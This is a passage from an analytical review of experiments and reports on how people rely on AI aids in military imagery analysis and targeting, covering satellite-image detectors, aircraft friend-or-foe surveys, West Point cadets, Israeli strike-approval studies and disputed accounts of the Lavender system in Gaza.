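A person who checks only the detector's candidates can correct its false alarms but not its misses. In most laboratory tasks, a participant who doubts that the detector found everything can look at the image again. The Missouri interface showed only the candidates and the ground immediately around them, so even a very sceptical analyst could not have found the missing site.

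Rapid checking can also become mechanical. Marcum and colleagues let people go back to earlier candidates because repeated keystrokes lead even experts to make mistakes. When nearly every correct answer is "reject", a person checking candidates might easily reject a real site out of habit, though the experiment did not measure how often this happened.

A detector can also make labelling errors that are easier to notice with more context. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* gives a hypothetical example from its camp-protection scenario. An officer opens the aerial images behind a threat analysis, and with this extra information the officer and the system identify some moving people as children playing. This is possible because the officer has access to the original images and time to look at them.

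### What makes overhead images hard for people

A detector is most useful if it finds what people tend to miss. Two online experiments in the early 2020s measured how well people search overhead images without aid. Participants saw a picture of an object, such as a ship, an aircraft or a tennis court, and were asked to mark every object of the same type in a satellite image. Every image contained at least one, but participants did not know how many. Experts had already labelled the images, so the researchers could score the answers.

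In the first experiment, 417 people searched 500 images. They found 68% of the targets, and 34% of the objects they marked were wrong. In the second, 249 people searched 200 of the same images. They found 72%, and 27% of their marks were wrong.

Target size mattered most in the first experiment. A statistical model of the results predicted that people would find more than 90% of targets about 100 pixels across, but fewer than 80% of those 66 pixels across or smaller. Half the targets were smaller than 66 pixels across. The second experiment found that people also missed more targets that were unclear or differed in colour from the example.

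Participants seemed unaware of the effect of colour. They rated images with unclear targets as harder, but not images whose targets differed in colour from the example. This could affect how they would use an AI aid, because someone who finds an image easy has little reason to accept a detector's suggestion that they missed something, even if people often get that image wrong.

Participants also marked too many objects when there were few to find. In images with one target, 57% of the marks were wrong. Army photo interpreters had made a similar proportion of errors with the convoy photographs of the 1950s. Participants may have expected more targets than there were and so marked doubtful objects.

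Some of these errors are disagreements about definitions. The researchers deliberately did not say whether, for example, a van counted as the same type of object as a saloon car, because real searches are often ambiguous too. They also provided no magnifying tool, although participants could enlarge the page in their browser. Professional analysts have better tools and more training, so the percentages are a poor estimate of their performance. The effects of size and clarity are more likely to apply to analysts, as Jeffrey found with trained interpreters and degraded photographs.

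People's misses can also affect the detector, because it learns from images that people have labelled. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) asked experts and non-experts to mark small solar panels in aerial images with 15-centimetre pixels. They missed panels more often than they marked something else as a panel. If a training set treats every unmarked area as background, each missed object trains the detector to ignore similar objects. The detector may then be weakest on the targets that people most need help finding.

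### Advice on counting cars

Few experiments measure reliance on AI advice about satellite images. Hood (2023) reports one of the most direct in *The Devil You Don't Know*. Hood worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, and wanted a task similar to the work of intelligence analysts.

Experienced professionals counted the four-door sedans in each of four satellite images. The images were blurry and contained two-door cars and hatchbacks that looked much like sedans. Two imagery analysts had established the correct counts. They agreed on 92% of their judgements and resolved the rest by discussion.

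Participants saw the image together with an AI aid's count, then entered their own. The experimenter simulated the aid by drawing its count for each answer at random from a range centred on the correct number, so the advice was right on average but could be too high or too low on any one image.

Half the experiment used a simple display that gave only the aid's count, and the other half used a fuller display with estimates from six supposed algorithms and a table of statistics on each. Participants learned to choose the algorithm with the lowest values on two of these statistics. In Hood's example, the six estimates ranged from 4 to 26 cars, and the best choice by those two statistics was 4.

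People with the fuller display counted more accurately but disliked the aid more. In a second experiment, where participants counted errors in a text instead of cars, Hood let some of them choose between the two displays. Those who could choose were more accurate than those who could not, whichever display they chose, and they disliked the aid less. Hood also found that people with the fuller display said they relied more on the AI, although their answers showed no such increase.

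The greater accuracy is hard to attribute to a better understanding of the advice, because the algorithms and their statistics were invented and the table contained no real evidence about the cars. The table may have made people work more carefully, or the wide spread of estimates may have warned them not to trust any one number. Either effect would be useful, but a designer could achieve it more simply, for example by asking people to count twice.

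Hood's measure of reliance is also a problem. It was the difference between a participant's count and the aid's, with a smaller difference indicating more reliance. Suppose an image contains 20 sedans, the aid suggests 26, and two people ignore it. One counts 20, a difference of 6, and the other counts 14, a difference of 12. The first person would appear to rely more on the aid, although neither used it.

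An answer-first design would avoid this. For a numerical task, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight given to advice = (final count − first count) / (advice − first count)

Someone who first counts 14, sees advice of 26 and changes their answer to 20 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. Someone who stays at 14 has a weight of 0. The measure works only when the first count and the advice differ.

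Hood compared two displays but had no group that counted without AI advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the aid improved accuracy. It also does not show how people would use a detector that draws a box around each car. An analyst can check a box by looking inside it, but has to count again to check a total. The analyst also cannot tell from a wrong total whether the aid missed a car or included a hatchback.

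### Detectors in operational use

The best-known military use of learned detectors on imagery is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. According to Hood, Maven's software searched footage of Islamic State fighters in Iraq and Syria for a set list of objects and events, then flagged any footage containing them and passed it to a person. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* dates the agency's responsibility for the imagery side of Maven to January 2023 and describes software that now detects and identifies objects in still images and video.

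Many users see these detections in a program called Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists computer-vision detection, target management and operational planning among the program's functions. The person who acts on a detection may therefore not be the imagery analyst who would once have found the object. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports a $28 million contract to give more NGA analysts access to the program.

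The agency has a strong reason to want this help, since its analysts have seen a "near tripling" of the imagery and mapping data reaching them, according to an agency fact sheet cited by Defense One (2025). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, gave two examples of Maven's benefits. He said analysts had gone through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision (Defense Daily, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*). He also said one military team in an exercise had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

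Both figures measure quantity or speed, and neither shows how many targets the analysts missed or how many false detections they accepted. If the number of analysts and their working hours did not change, 40% more imagery would mean about 29% less time per image. The detector may have saved them from looking at empty ground, or they may have checked its output less carefully. The Missouri study remains more informative on this point, despite its age and small groups, because it reports errors as well as time.

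In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the agency, argues that the technology is mature and that institutions are holding it back. Pierson reports that, as of January 2026, analysts still did much of the work of scanning images, identifying objects and assessing changes by hand. They treated a detector's output as advice even when the detector performed better than people working alone. Pierson attributes this partly to training and professional pride, and partly to analysts' personal responsibility for judgements that may lead to military action.

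Pierson also describes practical obstacles. Secrecy rules can prevent developers from getting the images they need to retrain a detector. Identifying an object as a tank may be enough for general analysis, but choosing targets can require more detailed labels that distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, two similar Russian tanks. Analysts also have little official guidance on what to do with a detector's confidence score, although the Missouri scores illustrate why they need it.

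Some of the reluctance Pierson describes may be algorithm aversion, but some may be sensible caution. Pierson gives no measured comparison of analysts and detectors, so readers cannot tell how much good advice the analysts reject. An analyst who insists on checking a detector that has not been tested on a new type of terrain is not necessarily underrelying on it.

The agency has started to accredit detectors. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process for validating companies' models for national security work. Accreditation could give analysts better grounds for trusting a model. But Hood recommends that agencies measure the accuracy of people and AI working together as well as the accuracy of the AI alone, since users can still make poor decisions with a good detector if they misread its scores or stop checking.

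Pierson proposes making machine detection the normal first step and requiring a justification for scanning by hand. The Missouri results support the first half of the proposal more than the second. Checking candidates saved a great deal of time, but only the people who scanned by hand found the sixteenth site.

An agency could keep most of the time saving by having analysts search a random sample of the areas where the detector found nothing. At the Missouri searchers' speed, searching 5% of the study area would take about three hours. A sample of that size would have had only about a 5% chance of including the missing site, so the agency would have to combine results from many searches to estimate how often its detector misses a target.

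## Friend-or-foe identification experiments, 2022 to 2026

Political scientists who study AI in war wanted to know how people's knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it affect their reliance on it. Researchers who test imagery detectors can usually recruit only a few analysts, but the political scientists needed thousands of participants, and therefore a visual task that an untrained person could learn in a few minutes. They asked participants to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI aid or a human analyst.

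In two accidents in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the missile system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

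Horowitz and Kahn ran their survey in 2022 and published the final version of the study in a journal in 2024. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by three features: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then had ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the hardest pictures, one of the three features was completely covered.

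In the test rounds, participants gave an answer, then saw advice from a "team member" and could change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described this adviser either as having had extensive testing and training for the task, or as still going through them. The wording was otherwise identical, so any difference in behaviour would be due to the label. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

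Unknown to participants, the survey assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. Both were right about half the time.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The description of the adviser made little difference, and extensive testing raised the switch rate by less than two percentage points. People switched more often for the human than for the AI when the adviser was well tested, but the reverse was true when it was less tested. Harder pictures raised the switch rate by about four points. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right. Horowitz and Kahn had about 80,000 aided judgements, enough to detect differences too small to find in a laboratory study of 50 people.

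The survey's main weakness is that participants did the task badly. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five on the practice pictures, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. These pictures were complete and untimed, so many participants must have misunderstood the instructions or not tried hard. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so much of the switching may have been sensible or careless rather than a sign of automation bias.

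### The curve between knowledge and switching

Horowitz and Kahn based their main prediction on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should.

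The researchers measured each person's background in AI in three ways. Familiarity was how much the person had heard or read about AI. Experience covered programming and the use of applications the person recognised as AI. Knowledge was the score on two quiz questions so difficult that only 25 people answered both correctly. The researchers combined the three measures into an index from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve for the probability of switching after AI advice.

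| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fit the prediction, but the fall is less certain than the table suggests. In the fitted model for the combined index, the log-odds of switching change with a person's score *b* by

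1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

This expression is zero at a score of 0, peaks at 0.42, and returns to zero at 0.83. It gives a switch rate of 16% only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86. The model therefore predicts a rate of about 20% for the most knowledgeable participants, the same as for people with no background. The raw switch rates also fell among people with above-average scores, so the curve probably does bend, but the model provides little evidence that experts switch less than people who know nothing about AI.

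The vertical axis is also a problem because it shows all switching, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, although Horowitz and Kahn call the curve one of automation bias. A switch rate of 20% could reflect distrust at one end of the curve and good judgement at the other, as their theory requires, or the same thing at both ends.

Their appendix has better evidence on this point. Among people who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests people with more background were better at choosing when to switch. However, the study did not assign AI background, so people with more of it may also have paid more attention to the pictures.

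### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported that participants were much more willing to switch. They ran one experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and another with 423 American adults online. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone and had to kill enemies without harming civilians. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

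In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial images of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a tilde (~), meaning civilian allies. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

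The robot had told participants it could process such images but might make mistakes. It actually processed no images, and agreed with half of each participant's answers and disagreed with the other half.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
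| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports that the accuracy of people's final choices fell from about 70% to about 50%. These rounded figures apply only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, nearly everyone kept their first answer, so accuracy over all trials would have fallen to about 63% for the students and 53% for the online group.

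The reversal rates are also closer to Horowitz and Kahn's 23% than they appear, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the 23% covers all rounds with advice. Advice that is randomly right half the time contradicts about half of a person's answers, regardless of skill. If people rarely switched after an adviser agreed with them, Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country sample changed its answers in about 46% of disagreements.

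The robot's physical presence and appearance made little difference. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than the same figure projected on a screen. Online, people reversed 68% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65% when a plain device disagreed through a text box. Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

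When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement contained no information. The boxes on the 1990s radar maps had similarly made observers more confident but no more accurate.

### What random advice without feedback can show

Much of the fall in accuracy follows from the experimental design. When a robot contradicts someone who is right 72% of the time, the robot is wrong in 72% of those disagreements, so anyone who often defers to it will lose accuracy.

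The same behaviour would have helped with a better aid. The students' averages imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. If they had switched at the same rates with an aid that was right 90% of the time and whose errors were unrelated to theirs, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 86%, because the aid would have contradicted a right answer in about 7% of trials and a wrong one in about 25%. Always following this aid would have given 90%, so their behaviour would have counted as underreliance.

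So the students were at least somewhat selective about which answers they reversed. The same calculation for the online group gives the opposite result: they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. This contradicts the paper's statistical model, so the published averages for that group may not all cover the same trials.

To judge whether people should have followed the robot, one needs to know what they could reasonably believe about it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) sets out a rational benchmark in which a person adds up the strength of their own evidence and the aid's, and goes with the total. If a source is right a share *p* of the time, the strength of its answer is

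ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

When the person and the aid disagree, the two strengths have opposite signs, so the person should side with whichever source they believe is more accurate, provided that the two sources' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Holbrook's online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so by their own beliefs they were right to defer to it often. They were also more likely to defer when they were unsure. Students who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

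Participants had little chance to discover that these beliefs were wrong. The robot had agreed with them in the practice trial, and they received no feedback afterwards. Their only clue was that it disagreed with them in six of the 12 trials. A participant who was right 72% of the time would expect about four disagreements with a 90% accurate robot, and would see six or more about one time in six. A participant who thought they were guessing would expect six disagreements with any robot, whatever its accuracy.

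Participants saw almost no signs of how well the aid worked, so the experiments are good evidence of how much people trust an unfamiliar machine at first, but weak evidence that they ignore signs of a bad one. People can learn when researchers reveal the right answers, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that they are more willing to trust accurate machines than inaccurate ones. But operators in the field often get no feedback either, so the lack of feedback is one of the more realistic parts of the design.

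Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task is less realistic. The aerial images contained no evidence about who was in the buildings, so participants were remembering symbols rather than interpreting pictures, and could not check the robot's opinion by looking again. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, and participants might have deferred just as readily to a person who claimed to have a better memory.

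### West Point cadets and young civilians

Both studies raise the question of whether soldiers would behave differently. In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz ran the aircraft task at the US Military Academy at West Point with Laura Resnick Samotin, who works there. *What is Human in Judgment?* presents their two competing predictions. The pressure to decide quickly might make future officers more prone to automation bias than civilians, or their training might make them less so. In either case, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion.

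The researchers emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small bonus in their course marks. The comparison group was 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups had an average age of about 22, but 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The cadets also knew more about AI. Fourteen per cent answered both quiz questions correctly, which almost nobody in the 2022 survey had done.

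Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI was more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice and the civilians in 23%, according to the paper's summary tables. The civilian figure matches the rate in the full 2022 survey. The paper's text gives rates about half as high, 6.5% and 11.6%, and does not explain the difference.

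According to the figures in the text, cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians treated the two almost alike. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The researchers regard the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given what the cadets had read, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. The result shows that cadets pay attention to claims about an aid's quality, which will help them only if the claims are true.

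The researchers based their main comparison on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the guide. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

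They concluded that cadets were less than half as prone to automation bias as the other group, that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both. The first conclusion is better supported than the other two.

### What the percentages count

The percentages in the four-cell reliance table seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted that answer, but the number of trials is too large for this. The civilians did 3,510 easier rounds and the cadets 1,180. An AI gave advice in about four-ninths of these, or roughly 1,560 and 524, which is close to the table's totals of 1,592 and 516. Trials with a disagreement would have been about half as many.

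Only about half of those rounds gave people a chance to follow wrong advice. In these rounds, the rate of automation bias was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The researchers' statistical model, fitted only to rounds with wrong advice, predicts almost the same rates: 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

Doing the same for right advice gives rejection rates of about 89% and 90%, which cannot be correct. Even if the civilians had been guessing, right advice would have contradicted their first answer only about 398 times, yet the paper reports 718 rejections. For cadets, guessing would have produced about 129 such disagreements, but the paper reports 229 rejections.

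The likely explanation is that the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it. Someone who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as rejecting correct advice. Most of the recorded algorithm aversion would then be agreement with the AI, which would explain why aversion appeared so much more common than automation bias. People who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, and kept their answer, would also count as correctly rejecting wrong advice.

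A fair rate of algorithm aversion would count only cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The number of such cases depends on how accurate the first answers were. The following estimates use practice accuracy, which was 77% for cadets and 52% for civilians, as an imperfect substitute for first-answer accuracy, and assume that exactly half the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
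|---|---|---|
| Right first answers that met wrong advice | 199 | 414 |
| Of these, abandoned | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |
| Wrong first answers that met right advice | 59 | 382 |
| Of these, corrected | 29 (49%) | 78 (20%) |
| Of these, kept (algorithm aversion) | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

On these estimates, cadets were much better than civilians at both resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice. The estimates for wrong advice are fairly robust, because the paper reports the number of abandoned answers directly. The estimates for right advice are very uncertain. The figure of 29 corrections by cadets comes from subtracting 229 from half of 516, and the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 51 because of chance variation in how often the advice was right.

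The civilian column also looks odd, because it implies that civilians gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. If their first answers were right more than about 65% of the time, which is possible if they improved after practice, the column would no longer imply this, and the groups would differ less in accepting right advice. The data are too weak to give a firm rate for either group, but the published figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are not evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms.

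### Whether training explains the difference

Cadets followed less of the wrong advice, and the press treated this as an effect of training. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) described the cadets as less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, although the experiment did not use a chatbot. Horowitz told the outlet that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military at present. The paper is more cautious than the headline and acknowledges that it cannot prove training was the cause.

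Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. By the benchmark for combining evidence, a civilian who is right 52% of the time has evidence with a strength of 0.08, and a cadet who is right 77% of the time has evidence with a strength of 1.21. If both believe that the AI is right 65% of the time, they should give its advice a strength of 0.62. The civilian should then follow the AI whenever they disagree, while the cadet should always keep their own answer. Two groups with the same opinion of AI and the same way of using advice could therefore behave very differently only because one was better at recognising aircraft.

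The researchers tried to allow for this. In their statistical model, the odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower for cadets than for civilians, even after adjusting for practice accuracy, AI background, beliefs about AI, age and sex. But practice accuracy was based on only five two-choice questions, which is a poor measure of skill, so adjusting for it removes only part of the effect of skill. If every civilian had the same true accuracy of 52%, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25, so about three-quarters of the variation in civilians' scores was probably luck.

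Carelessness could have a similar effect. A participant who clicked at random both times would start with the right answer and end with the wrong one in 25% of the trials with wrong advice, and would appear to have a strong automation bias. A modest share of such people among the civilians would account for much of the gap. It would also help explain the civilians' poor practice scores and their indifference to whether the adviser was well tested. A useful check would be how often people changed an answer after the adviser had agreed with it. Holbrook's participants did this only 1% to 2% of the time, so most of them were probably paying attention.

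The two groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, and the model did not adjust for nationality. The civilians took the survey in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT's release that November, and the cadets took it in 2025. The researchers argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their argument is reasonable for the first answer, but three years of reading about chatbots' mistakes could well affect how people respond to advice from "an AI algorithm". The cadets' greater doubts about AI's accuracy may partly reflect the later survey date.

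West Point also selects its students, who might have resisted wrong advice before they arrived. Every cadet in the study had been through the academy's training, so there were no untrained cadets for comparison. If knowledge of AI were the main reason for the cadets' better judgement, people with more AI background would probably follow less wrong advice, but AI background had no significant effect in the researchers' model. This is some evidence against the explanation, although the model could have missed a small effect or a curved one like that in the 2022 survey.

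The academy could test the effect of training directly by randomly assigning half of a class to take the aircraft task before a lesson on AI and the other half to take it afterwards. The two halves would then match, on average, in skill, nationality and year of testing. Researchers could also give everyone more practice rounds and use pictures of varying difficulty to compare cadets and civilians at the same level of accuracy.

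Such a test would still have no real consequences. In a study of Israeli strike approvals, perceived stakes were one of the factors that affected trust, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

An Australian study of officer cadets, with no civilians, offers a partial comparison. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed cadets short films of a person approaching a reconnaissance team. The cadets had to shoot if the person produced a weapon and hold fire if the person produced a camera or a phone. Some films carried a correct AI label, some an incorrect one and some none. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the objects had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the films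 for another 27 cadets, and again found no significant effect.

The trainees may have relied on their own judgement, as the West Point cadets seem to have done in most rounds. But with so few trainees and only 12 films each, the study could have missed a moderate effect, especially in the blurred films, where labels would be expected to matter most. Because the trainees gave no answer before seeing the label, the study also cannot show how often a label changed someone's mind.

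## Simulated targeting decisions by military personnel, 2024 to 2026

### From identifying a target to approving a strike

After a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as hostile, someone still has to decide whether to shoot it down. That decision also depends on what the attack would achieve, whom else it might kill and whether the law allows it. In the economic terms used in a paper from Brookings (2020), the first task is prediction, which means inferring missing information, and the second requires judgement, which means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. An AI aid makes a prediction when it labels a building as a command post, and an officer also has to make a judgement to approve a strike on it.

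An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes this judgement as a trade-off between the value of a military objective and its cost in money and lives. In a very simplified form, an officer who reasons this way will approve a strike if

p × V > H

where *p* is the probability that the target is genuine, *V* is the value of destroying a genuine target, and *H* is the weight the officer gives to the expected harm to civilians. If the harm weighs a fifth as much as the military gain, the officer needs to be only 20% sure of the target. If it weighs four-fifths as much, the officer needs to be 80% sure. Real decisions do not reduce to this sum, because the law also requires attackers to verify that a target is military, however low the expected harm. There is also no agreed unit for comparing a command post with a family.

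Two officers who are equally sure of a target can disagree about striking it, and no answer key can show which of them is right. Armed forces may also decide not to strike a lawful target, even when they have identified it correctly. This makes reliance harder to measure. Researchers can count how often people approve strikes that an aid recommends, but they can score an approval as overreliance only if they know that the aid has misidentified the target.

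Approving a strike also makes a person responsible for deaths, which could increase or decrease reliance on an aid. An officer might check the aid more carefully because a mistake would be terrible. But Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that people may also defer to a machine because sharing the decision with it eases their guilt, an effect known as moral buffering.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

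Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026), in *Black Box Warfare*, rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read intelligence about simulated targets, from either the AI system or human intelligence officers, and decided whether to approve a strike. An outline of the project, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether people would defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or distrust it because of its limits and because it was unclear who would answer for its mistakes.

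Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information eliminated this difference. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. If only the second experiment included this detail, the evidence for its effect comes from comparing separate experiments, which is weaker than randomly assigning participants in one experiment to different levels of detail.

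The researchers describe the preference for human sources as algorithm aversion, but a constant difference in how far officers trust the two sources could produce the larger gap in high-harm cases without any special fear of machines. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right about 90% of targets and the AI about 75%. If the expected harm to civilians weighs a fifth as much as the military gain, the officer will approve strikes from both sources. If it weighs four-fifths as much, the officer will approve only the human analysts' targets. Detailed source data could then close the gap by letting the officer judge the evidence directly, which would make it less important who compiled it.

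Whether this preference is a mistake depends on how accurate the two sources are. An officer who is more cautious about the less accurate source is behaving sensibly.

The reader's comment also reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. These differences fit the idea that approval depends on values as well as perception, so two participants could believe the same intelligence equally and still make different decisions.

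Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias. This is a fair conclusion if automation bias means deferring more to a machine than to a human, but it does not mean that participants checked the machine's work. Suppose officers never examine the evidence, and approve 90% of the targets that come from people and 80% of those that come from AI. Comparing the two sources would show algorithm aversion, but the officers would still approve 80% of the AI's mistakes. Automation bias can also mean letting an aid replace one's own checking. To rule that out, researchers would have to include targets that the aid had misidentified and measure how many of them participants rejected.

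For the same reason, the narrower gap in the second experiment does not show that explanations improved decisions. *Black Box Warfare* says in its abstract that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. But people could approve more AI targets either because they found good evidence in the source data or because three supporting facts reassured them. Another reader of the blog pointed out that an analyst who sees some of the inputs cannot tell whether the system has left others out. An aid that lists only the evidence in favour of a strike might narrow the gap just as much.

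Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, but argues more broadly that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed, without testing it, that commanders will defer to AI. The experiments give good reason to doubt that military personnel automatically prefer intelligence from a machine to intelligence from a person.

### Reports of quick approvals in Gaza

Press reports from the war in Gaza describe very different behaviour. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting systems. They said that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male. The officer said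 the human role was often no more than a "rubber stamp".

According to the report, as reposted by iSideWith, the army gave officers permission to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after a check of a sample of targets. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. The magazine also reported that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

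Checking the target's sex could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a civilian man from a militant. If the error rate was 10%, most of the errors could therefore have passed this check. *Black Box Warfare* puts the number of Lavender's targets at more than 37,000, according to a passage that another reader quoted on Schneier on Security. Reviewing 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or almost 6,200 hours at ten minutes each.

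The Israeli military disputes these reports. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the harm to civilians. The military also told the Washington Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. Tal Mimran, an expert on law and military technology, told SIGNAL Media that after a system had found a target, he took part in deliberations in which a team of experts weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of an attack.

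Some of these accounts could be true at the same time. The military's reply mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. Analysts may have examined some targets carefully and others hardly at all, depending on the system, the unit and the stage of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and argues that the crucial question is whether anyone analysed and vetted a target between the machine's initial output and the strike. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final signature after a thorough review, but not for the whole review. The two sides do contradict each other on whether Lavender identified militants.

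Other reports support the claim of limited checking but do not settle it. An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), David Kovar, an outside specialist in AI and cybersecurity, also said that Israel had not used people to validate its targets. The officers in the +972 report had direct experience, but there were only six, all were anonymous, and they estimated times from memory. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. Records of how long officers spent on each target, how many they rejected and which identifications later proved wrong would be much better evidence than either side's description.

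### Why both findings could be true

The reports of quick approvals, if accurate, do not necessarily conflict with the experiments. The experiments compared two sources, while the reports concern how much checking people did. An officer could slightly prefer human intelligence and still approve an AI target in 20 seconds for lack of time to examine it.

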